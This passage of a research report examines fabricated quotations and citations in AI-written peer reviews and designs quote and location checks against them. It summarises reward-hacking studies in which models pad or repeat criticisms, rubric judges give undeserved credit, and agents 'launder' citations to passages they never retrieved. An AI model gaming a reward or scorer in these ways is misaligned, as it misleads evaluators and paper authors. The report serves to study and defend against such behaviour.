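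This is partly because base models rarely cite anything. In the OLMo 2 family, the base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, while the final release did so in 76.3%. An answer without citations can't contain a fake one, so base models' low rate of fake citations doesn't show that they are careful.

Most of the rise also came before any training on preferences or rewards. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. Fine-tuning doesn't reward models for looking well sourced. But because the reviews they imitate contain quotations and table numbers, reviewer models could likewise learn during fine-tuning to produce such details without learning to check them.

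#### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. One prompt contained only the question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations. For the original twelve checkpoints, the table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Checkpoints | Plain question | Citations requested | Change in percentage points |
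|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The request's effect therefore differed by 47.8 points between the two groups. With fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. The fall among base models is less reliable than the rise among post-trained ones. The rate for the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as a post-trained model's would, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

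A request for citations may also lead to longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. To separate the two effects, another prompt called for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of these answers, about 28 percentage points less than with the request for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

The number of citations explains much of the higher fabrication rate. Answers contained an average of 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 under the length-matched prompt. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if even one of its citations was fake, so more citations raise the rate even if each citation is no more likely to be fake. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, holding the number of citations fixed reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, with the odds ratio falling from 6.75 to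 2.28.

#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for little-cited works. A model is unlikely to recall such a work, but a citation to it looks reasonable, so a model that had learned to appear well sourced would benefit most from inventing citations of this kind.

Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor only 1.09 times as large for little-cited works as for well-known ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.36 after correction for multiple tests). The analysis of twelve checkpoints had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The analysis of fifteen had an 83% chance and gave a ratio of 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. These results count against the idea that post-training teaches models to fabricate selectively where it is most advantageous, but they are consistent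 with a general habit of citing too readily.

#### What a careless evaluator would reward

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that compared answers on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. On pairs of answers from a model family that was not in its training data, it ranked the final release's answer above the base model's 85.8% of the time.

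When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, largely because 856 of the 904 such pairs were ties. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and convincing-looking names and formats added almost nothing. Half of its training data came from post-trained models, so the test shows which kind of output a citation-counting reward would favour, but not that any developer had used one.

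#### The verdict

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The main alternative explanation to reward hacking is instruction-following. Post-trained models are better at doing what a prompt asks, and a model told to give two citations but unable to look anything up may invent them to comply. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

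The exact rates are also uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, about 78% of those the procedure labelled fabricated were fabricated, and it caught about 78% of the fabrications. Naboulsi was the only human annotator. Partway through the work, the judge model became more likely to label citations fabricated. Still, the gap between base and post-trained models appeared in all three subject areas and under two versions of the checking procedure, although it was 33.5 points under the registered version rather than 47.8.

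A reviewer model has the paper in front of it and can copy real sentences, whereas Naboulsi's models had to rely on memory. A request for citations may therefore have a weaker effect in reviews, at least for quotations.

### Rewards for more criticism and more content

The concern that training can teach models to appear correct when they aren't predates this work. According to Naboulsi, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead evaluators even though no one had trained them to do so. Wen and colleagues also found that a detector trained on intentionally misleading output did not recognise output that misled unintentionally.

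Naboulsi had similar difficulty detecting fake citations. A classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using an 8-billion-parameter model's internal activations did no better than chance on that model's citations. A classifier trained on citations scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain some information about which citations are fake, but a general truth detector may miss it.

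#### Critics that multiply their criticisms

Criticising chatbot answers is a task closer to reviewing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two answers, write criticisms and choose the better answer. Rewarding only the final choice was not enough, because a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with flawed criticisms in 26% of cases. The team therefore added a reward for criticisms that resembled those of human annotators.

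The team first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also makes. Suppose a human makes three criticisms. If a model writes three and two of them match, its recall is 2/3. If it writes twenty and covers all three, its recall is 1, although the other seventeen match nothing. The trained model learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward went up.

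The team then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model with twenty criticisms has a precision of 3/20 and an F1 of 0.26, while the model with three has an F1 of 0.67. Scoring by F1 removed the advantage of writing many different criticisms, but late in long training runs the model began to repeat the same ones. Its outputs became extremely long, and the similarity reward kept rising even as its choices between answers became less accurate.

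The team doesn't give the arithmetic behind this, but it could work as follows. Suppose a human makes two criticisms and the model makes three, only one of which matches a human criticism. The model's precision is 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 0.4. If the model makes the matching criticism nine times, and the scorer counts each copy as a separate match, precision rises to 9/11 and F1 to 0.62. The reward required an F1 above 0.5, so repetition alone would earn it. The team responded by instructing the scoring model to look for repeated arguments first.

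In both cases, critics produced more of what the reward counted, with no benefit to the task. The team did not count how many of the extra criticisms were false, so this is evidence of padding but not of fabrication.

#### Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring false content. They used medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and separated two ways the reward can go wrong. In verifier failure, the judge model gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric limitation, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

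The team measured verifier failure by having three stronger judge models check the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

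With the weaker judge, a growing share of what the model learned was therefore how to earn undeserved credit. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea instead of the required one. A judge of review comments could make similar mistakes, such as deciding that a comment meets the criterion "points out that the result in Table 2 comes from a single run" when it only mentions Table 2.

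A stronger judge did not overcome the rubric's limitations. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

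Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a statement or that penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

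This is the best available evidence that a reward for including things can make a model less accurate. Rubrics for review comments can have the same imbalance, as the actionability and specificity scales in *RbtAct* do. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link to rubric structure a correlation because they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also trained only once with each combination of settings, and studied answers to questions rather than paper reviews.

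### Incentive or ordinary error?

Ordinary error can explain much of the fabrication that researchers have observed. Models invented references before Su and colleagues applied any reward, and most of the rise in Naboulsi's study appeared after fine-tuning. *HalluPeer* (2026) found similar mistakes in NeurIPS conference reviews written by people, who had no training reward. If error explained all of it, better access to the paper and stronger models should reduce fabrication, whatever the specificity scorer rewards.

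The strongest support for the incentive explanation comes from experiments where researchers controlled the reward. When they rewarded self-praise, extra criticisms or the presence of certain content, models usually produced more of it, often while their real performance got worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general reason: a scorer gives the same reward to many outputs of different quality, and training pushes the model towards whichever are easiest to produce. The paper lists invented justifications among the results.

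The two explanations are compatible. A reviewer model that sometimes misreports a table number will produce a few false but specific comments by accident. If the scorer can't distinguish them from true ones, GRPO can reinforce them and make them more frequent. *ActReview* used a reward that removed the benefit of invented content, and the rate of invented weaknesses fell, which also fits this account.

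A specificity reward may not increase every form of fabrication equally. A reviewer model can easily copy a real sentence from the paper, so inventing one would earn little extra reward. Finding a sentence that supports a serious criticism is much harder, and so is designing an experiment that would settle whether the criticism is right. The reward might therefore produce more real quotations attached to weak criticisms than invented quotations. It might also produce detailed fixes that don't work. No one has tested this, and an experiment that searched only for invented quotations would miss the weak criticisms and the faulty fixes.

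## How can quotations and page, section or line references be checked?

A quotation is usually the easiest part of a review comment to check, because only the paper has to be searched. Citations of outside work, like those Naboulsi studied, are harder to check, because failing to find a work doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. A quote check tests whether the quoted words occur in the paper, and a location check tests whether a cited section, table, page or line exists and holds the content attributed to it. Ordinary programs can do most of this checking without a judge model, but their results depend on how accurately another program converted the PDF to text.

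### The quote check

The check takes a comment and the text of the paper, and works in five steps:

1. Extract the quoted spans, meaning the words between quotation marks and any passage that the comment sets apart as a quotation. Skip the titles of other works and words that the comment attributes to someone else.
2. Normalise the quotation and the paper in the same way. Change capitals to lower case, reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, split ligatures (single printed characters that join letters, such as "fi") and rejoin words that a line break has divided. Replace each formula with a placeholder.
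3. Search the paper for the exact normalised quotation.
4. If that fails, find the passage that most resembles the quotation and measure how similar the two are.
5. Return "match", "near match" or "absent", with the position of the passage and, for a near match, the words that differ.

For the invented sentence about OOD data in the earlier example, the result is "absent", since no passage in the paper resembles it.

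Normalisation can introduce errors. The standard Unicode routine that splits ligatures also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10² becomes 102. A program that removes all punctuation makes 14.3 and 1.43 identical. Rejoining "state-of-the-" and "art" across a line break can produce "state-of-theart". Removing hyphens between letters from both texts avoids that last problem, as long as the program keeps minus signs and decimal points.

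The placeholder for formulas is a compromise. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with earlier work, and it reports that PDF extraction gives unstable results for equations, symbols, subscripts and matrices. With a placeholder, the check can still match the words around a formula, but it has to report that it did not check the formula itself.

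The check should search the same text that the reviewer model received. If the extraction program garbled a word, the model may copy the garbled version, which will still match, or correct it, which won't. The text must also be complete. Żurawicki and colleagues cut each paper off at 50,000 tokens, which mostly affects appendices, and the first stage of OpenNovelty stops at the reference list. A quote check that searched either shortened text could label a genuine quotation from an appendix "absent".

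A quote check can also show that a reviewer was wrongly accused of an error. The *HalluPeer* team ran an error detector on human reviews and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. Some were false alarms in which the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper, and a quote check would have found those words there.

### How similar is similar enough?

Step 4 needs a measure of similarity. A common one uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

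similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Suppose a paper contains the words "the method does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10" (a standard collection of small images), and a comment quotes them without "not". The original has 48 characters, and removing "not" and the space after it takes four deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 4/48, or about 0.92, even though the quotation now means the opposite of the original.

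Extraction errors can give a genuine quotation the same score or a lower one. Many conference templates print line numbers in the margin, and an extraction program can insert one into the middle of a sentence. Some programs also drop ligatures.

| Quotation in the comment | Text extracted from the paper | Edits | Similarity | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the method does improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 | the method does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.92 | No |
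| the method does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 | the method does not 312 improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.92 | Yes |
| the coefficient of the first term is fixed | the coecient of the rst term is xed | 7 | 0.83 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.9 would accept the reversed quotation and reject the faithful one about the coefficient. All three quotations would pass at 0.8, and none would pass at 0.95. Longer quotations make the problem worse, because dropping "not" from a 200-character passage leaves a similarity of 0.98.

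A better rule depends on which characters differ as well as how many. A program can recognise 312 as a stray line number if 311 and 313 appear nearby. It can test for lost ligatures by deleting "ffi", "ff", "fi" and "fl" from both texts and searching again, which turns the third example into an exact match. If the remaining difference is a whole word or a number, the result should be at most a near match, however high the similarity. Changes to negations, quantities, comparisons and words such as "all" and "only" are especially suspect. The similarity score is still useful for finding the closest passage, but it shouldn't be the only test of whether the quotation is faithful.

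### Verified quotes in question answering

Quote checks predate automated peer review. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of GopherCite, a question-answering model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite writes a claim, the title of a source document and a quotation from that document, with special markers around each part so a program can extract the quotation without guessing what ordinary quotation marks mean.

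GopherCite uses constrained sampling to keep its quotations verbatim. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once GopherCite opens a quotation with a special marker, a program blocks every token that would make the quotation differ from a continuous passage in the supplied documents. In principle, this makes it impossible to invent a quotation inside the markers. A developer could apply the same method to a reviewer model, with the paper as the only source, but the model could still invent quotations in ordinary quotation marks outside the markers.

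During reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues also used a program to penalize quotations that did not match the source exactly, apart from capital letters. The program applied the same penalty to empty or very short quotations and to titles that weren't among the supplied documents. Checking the titles is a simple location check. They needed the penalty even with constrained sampling because their implementation of it was an incomplete prototype.

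Menick and colleagues found that, after brief fine-tuning and without constrained sampling, their largest model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time, even though it had access to the source. Newer models probably copy more reliably, but this result is a reason to check quotations even when a reviewer model has the whole paper in its input.

Verbatim quotations also aren't always useful. On questions that called for explanations, human raters found 20.7% of answers plausible and supported when an untuned model chose its own quotations under constrained sampling. The figure was 42.1% when the model wrote only the answer and a program picked the passage with the most similar wording. The two set-ups also selected their answers differently, so the gap isn't due to the quotations alone. GopherCite reached 66.9% after further training and with a second model choosing the best of 16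 answers.

### Quote checks in debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another model, saw the arguments but not the story. To help the judge, a program converted each marked quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation and searched for an exact match. It then labelled the quotation as verified or unverified.

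Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the possible answers, and 76% of the time with debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. The quote check was one part of the debate set-up. In a separate test with model judges, removing quotations lowered accuracy, and Khan and colleagues explain that models arguing for the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Arguments made only of quotations led to better verdicts than quotations mixed with free text. Of 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

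However, model judges sometimes accepted quotations labelled "unverified", despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues revised the prompts to reduce the problem. This suggests that, for reviewer models, a program should enforce the result of a quotation check, because a judge model may ignore a warning attached to a comment. Khan and colleagues' check also ignored any quotation outside the special markers. A developer who uses markers should check ordinary quotation marks as well, or a model could avoid the check by leaving the markers out.

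### A quote check for research papers

If OpenNovelty's language model finds that an earlier paper undermines a claim of novelty, it must supply quotations from both papers. A program then searches for them, and if it can't verify the evidence, it changes the verdict to say that the earlier paper does not refute the claim. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may discard some correct findings, because they consider a false accusation more harmful to authors than a missed one. They have run the system on more than 500 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference.

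The search allows for imperfect copies. It uses fragments of the quotation, called anchors, that are at least 20 characters long, and an anchor counts as found if at least 60% of its tokens match the paper. The program then calculates a confidence score:

confidence = 0.7 × average coverage of the anchors found + 0.3 × share of anchors found

Coverage is the share of an anchor's tokens that match. The program halves the score if the anchors it finds are more than 300 tokens apart. A quotation passes if its score is above 0.6.

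As published, this formula is very permissive. Suppose only one of a quotation's ten anchors appears in the paper, and it matches word for word. The average covers only the anchors found, so it is 1, and the share found is 0.1. The confidence is then 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so the quotation passes even though nine tenths of it may be invented. A quotation also passes if all ten anchors match at just 60%, since 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72. But a quotation with widely separated parts cannot pass, because halving limits its score to 0.5.

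Averaging over all ten anchors would fix the first problem. The first quotation's average coverage would then be at most 0.64, even if each of the other nine anchors fell just short of 60%, and its confidence would be only 0.10 if nothing in those nine matched. The second quotation would still pass, so the check would also need a rule about which words may differ.

### Ellipses, short quotations, paraphrases and figures

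Reviewers can legitimately use an ellipsis to shorten a quotation. The sample answers that Menick and colleagues used to teach their format include such cases, one of which jumps from "The balance sheet" to a later statement about it. But leaving words out can also reverse the meaning. If a paper says "the method does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10", a reviewer can quote it as "the method does ... improve accuracy on CIFAR-10", and both parts will match the paper exactly. The program should therefore search for each part separately, require the parts to appear in the right order and close together, and return the omitted words. If those words include "not", the program should reject the match.

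Finding a very short quotation in a paper is no evidence that the reviewer read the passage, because almost any paper contains phrases such as "we use" or "the results". Not finding one is more informative, especially if it's supposed to be a distinctive term. Short quotations should match exactly, since approximate matching can confuse terms such as "ResNet-50" and "ResNet-18", which are different neural networks but have a similarity of 0.78. If a short quotation occurs in many places, the comment also needs a location.

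Reviewers also put quotation marks around paraphrases. A reviewer might complain that the authors call their method "always reliable" when the paper describes it as "robust in all settings". The quote check returns "absent", and the quotation counts as fabricated under this report's definition, even if the paraphrase is fair. Accepting any passage with a similar meaning would defeat the purpose of the check. A developer can instead tell the reviewer model to use quotation marks only for exact words, and show it the closest passage in the paper so that it can correct the comment.

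Words inside a figure may not appear in the extracted text, and extraction can scramble the cells of a table. Zhang and colleagues' system doesn't analyse figures, tables, diagrams or pseudocode. If a comment attributes a quotation to a figure that the program can't read, the program should report "could not check" rather than "absent". Optical character recognition, which reads text from an image of the page, can recover some of the missing text. Żurawicki and colleagues used an optical character recognition model because it preserved equations and tables better than an ordinary PDF parser.

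### The location check

Checking page, section and line references starts with an index of the paper. The index lists the number, title, start and end of each section, and the number, caption and content of each figure, table and equation. It also records where each page starts and, if the template prints line numbers, where each line starts. Appendices need their own entries, since "Table A1" and "Table 1" are different tables.

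In *ReGround*, Basch, Qu and Gurevych (2026) built a similar index for 3,656 papers to link reviewers' comments to passages in the papers. They made the links by following the references in authors' replies. One program extracted numbered lines, sections and captions from each PDF. They needed a second for paragraphs, because ordinary PDF parsing doesn't reliably preserve their boundaries, and a third to extract the figures and tables as images.

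With the index in place, the check has three steps:

1. Find the references in the comment with text patterns that recognise forms such as "Sec. 4.2", "Tab. 3" and "lines 210–215".
2. Look up each reference in the index. If there is no such entry, return "does not exist".
3. Test whether the quoted or described content lies within the part of the paper that the entry covers. If it doesn't, search the rest of the paper and return "wrong location" with the correct place, if there is one.

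The first step is already common in research on peer review. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, for example, uses patterns to find many kinds of reference, but only counts the matches. The second step would catch the invented comment's references to Section 7.2 and Table 9.

*ProReviewer* checks during training whether its reviewer model's references exist. The model reads a paper section by section and logs its findings, and it loses a point whenever it asks for a section that doesn't exist or refers to an entry that isn't in its log. A human audit found that the cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points in its reviews, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper, so a review could correctly cite an entry that was itself wrong.

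The third step is simple for a quotation because the quote check has already returned its position. If the comment cites Section 4 and the words are in Section 4.2, the location is correct. Page references need some tolerance because the number printed on a page may differ from the page's position in the PDF.

Descriptions of what a table or section contains are harder to check. If a comment cites Table 3 for the learning rates, a program can search the caption, headings and cells for "learning rate". But a comment that "Table 2 shows a gain of 0.4 points" may be right even if 0.4 is not in the table, because the reviewer may have subtracted 90.8 from 91.2. The program would have to check the differences between cells before rejecting the number. For broader descriptions, a judge model can read the cited part of the paper. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting deficient machine-written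 reviews, instructs its verifier to retrieve the exact section that a review mentions.

A similarity score is a poor substitute for reading the passage. Basch and colleagues converted comments and passages into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning, then compared them on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Comments and the passages that authors had cited in reply averaged only 0.377. Critical comments often use different words from the passages they concern, and many of the passages contain something the reviewer overlooked.

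Comments that give no location are even harder to check. In *ReGround*, the best method placed the right passage among its top ten candidates only 21% of the time when it had to search paragraphs, sections and captions together. The test left out comments that already named the passage, because simple text matching can resolve those. Requiring reviewer models to give a quotation or a location for each criticism therefore makes their comments much easier to check.

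### Why line numbers fail

Line numbers are the most precise kind of reference and the easiest to break. If a comment cites line 310 and the authors then add three lines on an earlier page, the passage moves to line 313 and line 310 contains different text. Switching from one column to two changes all the line breaks, and published versions often have no line numbers.

Reviewers still rely on line numbers. *NLPeer* (2022), a collection of papers and reviews, links explicit references in the reviews to paragraphs in the papers. Line numbers account for 64% of the linked paragraphs in its 2022 data from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language research, and 57% in its data from the 2017 ACL conference. A location check that ignored line numbers would miss most of the explicit links in those reviews.

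Basch and colleagues call line numbers formatting artifacts and replace each one with the paragraph that contains it. They use the original submission because that is the version the reviewers read. This also avoids mismatched table numbers, since inserting a new table after Table 2 turns the old Table 3 into Table 4. Authors' replies can cause further confusion because they mention planned changes and new experiments. Basch and colleagues used a language model to filter out these references and references to other papers. This step removed about 23% of their comment–passage pairs.

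Reviewer models often read a paper as Markdown, a plain-text format, and Żurawicki and colleagues point out that converting a paper to Markdown often loses its layout. If the printed line numbers are lost, a model can only count lines in its own input or guess. A developer can avoid this by numbering the paragraphs in the input, asking the model to cite those numbers and having a program translate them into the lines of the submitted PDF. Storing a short quotation with each reference makes it possible to find the passage again in a later version of the paper.

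### Measured accuracy

A literature search found no published report of how often a quote check or location check on papers from 2025 or 2026 accepts a fabricated quotation or reference, or rejects a genuine one. Zhang and colleagues plan to compare their system's verdicts on novelty with those of experts, but they give no results for its quote check.

The closest measurement for page, section and line references comes from Basch and colleagues, who inspected 316 of the passages their program had linked to reviewers' comments. They judged five (1.58%) to be broader than necessary, such as a whole section where a subsection would do. In a subset of 100 comments, every linked passage was relevant. These results suggest that programs can follow genuine references well, but they don't show how well a program would detect false ones, because the references came from authors who knew their own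 papers.

*EGTR-Review* (2026) measures whether its reviewer models' comments can be traced to a source, but three researchers judged this by hand for 50 papers. The audit in *ProReviewer* also measured the quality of a model's output, not the accuracy of an automatic check.

Researchers could test a check directly and inexpensively by copying genuine sentences from recent papers and altering them. They would need to copy the sentences from images of the pages, because extracted text would contain the same errors as the text the check searches. They could then remove a negation, change a digit, join parts of two sentences with an ellipsis or replace a sentence with an invented one. To test location references, they could change section and table numbers. Separate error rates for each kind of alteration would show whether a check that catches complete inventions also catches a missing "not".

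The rate of false rejections matters most when fabrication is rare. Suppose reviewer models produce 1,000 quotations, of which 40 are fabricated, and a check catches all 40 but also rejects 5% of the genuine ones. It then rejects 88 quotations, and 48 of them, more than half, are genuine. A developer who removed every comment with a rejected quotation would lose more comments with genuine quotations than with fabricated ones, and a developer who used the check in training would penalise the model for accurate quotations.

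## What if the quotation is real but does not support the criticism?

A quote check can stop a reviewer model from inventing sentences, but the model can still copy a real sentence and attach a false criticism to it. Suppose the authors of a paper chose the learning rate on a validation set, which is data kept apart for choosing settings. A reviewer model writes:

> Section 4.1 says "we select the learning rate on the validation set", so the test data leaked into training.

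The quoted words appear in Section 4.1, so the comment passes both the quote check and the location check. The criticism is still wrong, because a validation set is separate from the test data, and choosing settings on it is the standard way to avoid the alleged leak.

If a reward checks only whether quotations exist, an automated reviewer may learn to replace invented quotations with real but irrelevant ones, since almost any sentence in the paper would pass the check.

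Three questions need separate answers:

1. Do the words exist in the paper? A text search can answer this.
2. Did the model read them before it wrote the comment? This takes a record of what the model received.
3. Do they support the point? Someone, or another model, has to judge what the passage means and whether the criticism follows from it.

Whether the model read the passage it cites matters little if its input included the whole paper. It matters more if the model opens one section at a time or searches for other articles, because it can then cite a real passage it never opened and guess the contents.

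### Citing a real passage that the model never retrieved

*HERALD* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) tested whether rewards for search agents detect this. Search agents are language models that look up documents and answer questions with citations. The paper took logged outputs, changed one thing in each and scored both versions with the same reward. An edit succeeded if the edited version scored at least as high as the original. This method tests a reward without training a model on it.

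One edit deleted all the searches but kept the answer and its citations. Another replaced a citation with a document number that didn't exist. The third, which the team calls citation laundering, replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved from the document collection.

The base reward combined answer quality, grounding, format, search effort and several other terms. It rejected every deleted search and every non-existent document on the 593 questions in the main test. Laundering sometimes worked, partly because the base reward penalized it only lightly. One term averaged seven warning flags and had a weight of 0.55, so a single flag lowered the reward by only about 0.08 points (0.55/7).

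Liu and colleagues then tried a separate penalty of 1.2 points for citing an unretrieved passage, and a larger set of penalties that included this one. The table shows how often laundering succeeded. In the middle column, a program chose the replacement by its word overlap with the question and answer. In the last column, the program tried up to eight replacements and kept whichever scored highest.

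| Reward | Replacement chosen by word overlap | Highest-scoring replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| Base reward with the 1.2-point penalty | 0% | 0% |
| Larger bundle of penalties | 1.69% | 3.37% |

With zero successes on 593 questions, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.50% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/593)). When the penalty was half as strong, 3.2% of the highest-scoring replacements still succeeded.

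The result held for outputs from four models on one of the benchmarks. With the base reward, the highest-scoring replacement succeeded in 10.6% to 19.6% of cases, depending on the model. The 1.2-point penalty again reduced this to zero, while the larger bundle reduced it to between 4.7% and 8.4%.

### How penalties cancel

The larger bundle did worse because the program's citation swap could remove one of its penalties. That penalty subtracted 0.8 points if the agent cited a passage that the benchmark's annotators had not listed as evidence. Some original answers already had this penalty, and replacing the citation with a listed passage removed it, even though the agent had never retrieved the new passage.

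Liu and colleagues give the numbers for one such case:

| Effect of swapping the citation | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Change in the base reward | +0.814 |
| New penalty for citing an unretrieved passage | −1.200 |
| Result with the 1.2-point penalty alone | −0.386 |
| Old penalty for citing an unlisted passage disappears | +0.800 |
| Result with the larger bundle | +0.414 |

The base reward probably rose because the new passage matched the annotations better. A 0.775 increase in the grounding score, multiplied by its weight of 1.05, would account for the whole gain.

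The highest-scoring replacement succeeded in 13.92% of cases where the answer already had the 0.8-point penalty, and in 0.22% of the others. An extra penalty can help an edit that exchanges one violation for another, but not one that leaves existing violations in place.

A reward for review comments could have the same flaw. Suppose it deducts 0.8 points for quoting an irrelevant passage and 1.2 points for quoting a section that the model never opened. If the model replaces an irrelevant quotation with a relevant-looking sentence from an unopened section, its penalty grows by only 0.4 points. Its total reward increases if the replacement raises the rest of the reward by more than that.

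The larger bundle also penalised about a quarter of the answers that had followed the rules on searching and citing, mostly because the list of approved passages was incomplete.

### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues trained one search agent with the base reward and another with the base reward plus the 1.2-point penalty. Both runs used the same starting model, questions and settings, and each generated about 5 million tokens. The team tested both agents on 256 questions from each of three benchmarks.

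The agent trained with the penalty had citation precision 2.02 percentage points higher and a rate of unsupported citations 1.69 points lower. Its answers were also correct more often, by 1.43 points, but that difference could be chance.

The penalty may not have caused these gains. It applied to only 18 of the 58,368 outputs generated during training, because the agent almost never cited an unretrieved passage on its own. Those 18 outputs fell into seven GRPO groups, and in two of them the penalty had no effect because every output in the group received it. Each reward was also used in only one training run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference.

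Natural violations did not fall either. In 3,072 sampled test answers from each agent, the one trained with the base reward never cited an unretrieved passage, while the one trained with the penalty did so six times. Six cases are too few to show that the penalty made the problem worse, but there is no sign that it helped. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the penalty makes the reward harder to exploit than that it changes what a model does.

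Liu and colleagues write that "proof of retrieval is not proof of semantic support." Even a perfect record of retrieval wouldn't show that the quotation supports the criticism.

### A reading log for a reviewer model

*ProReviewer* applies a similar idea to peer review. As its model reads a paper, it logs the authors' claims, its own open questions and its notes, along with the section each entry came from. The model can later mark a claim as supported, weak or invalid. The program rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that cites no log entry or cites one that doesn't exist.

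The training reward penalises references to missing entries, checks that the review is complete, and compares the review's rating with the average human rating. A judge model also scores technical depth and grounding.

For the human audit, two experienced reviewers took two strengths and two weaknesses from each of 30 reviews, which gave 120 points citing 172 log entries.

| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
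| The cited log entries support the point | 98.3% of points (118 of 120) |
| The log entry is faithful to the paper | 87.2% of entries (150 of 172) |
| The entries support the point and are all faithful | 84.2% of points (101 of 120) |

Most of the errors therefore arose when the model read the paper rather than when it turned its notes into a review. A check of the review against only the log would have accepted 118 points, including 17 that cited at least one unfaithful entry. Half of the points were strengths, so the audit provides less evidence about criticisms than its total suggests.

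#### Misread tables and added explanations

One common mistake was to take a number from the wrong row or column of a table. About 60% of these mistakes involved complex tables with merged or multi-level column headings. In one case, the log gave an error of 0.5251 for a setting called 70%/70%. The table lists 0.5336 for that setting, and 0.5251 belongs to the row for 90%/90%. Neither a quote check nor a location check would catch this, because 0.5251 does appear in the paper and in the right table. The mistake didn't reverse the comparison, since both settings had a lower error than the baseline, but it could have if the numbers had been closer.

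The other common error was to report a result correctly and then add an explanation that the authors never gave. One paper described a way to shrink a language model by removing some of its parts. At the highest compression, computation fell by 38%. The reviewing model recorded this figure in its log, but also attributed to the paper the explanation that the untouched attention layers accounted for most of the remaining computation. The final review used that explanation to criticise the method. It may be right, but the cited passage doesn't establish it. A reviewer can offer such an explanation as a hypothesis, as long as the comment doesn't attribute it to the paper.

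#### The effect of the log

To measure what the log contributes, the team replaced it with free-form reasoning. The average grounding score fell from 0.64 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest drop of any measure. Technical depth fell from 0.48 to 0.24, and verifiability from 0.40 to 0.34.

Automatic judges gave these scores. The drop in grounding suggests that the log makes comments more precise, but it doesn't show how many more of them are true. The human audit covered only the version with the log, so the version without it has no comparable accuracy figure.

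The log also takes more computation. The model uses about 135,000 tokens per paper over roughly 20 steps, while a system that reads the paper once uses about 20,000. At public prices for an 8-billion-parameter model, a review still costs less than one cent.

### Rewarding support directly

Developers of search agents and fact-checking models have trained them with rewards that depend on whether the evidence supports the claim. To decide this, developers mainly either ask a judge model or compare the cited passages with a list made by people.

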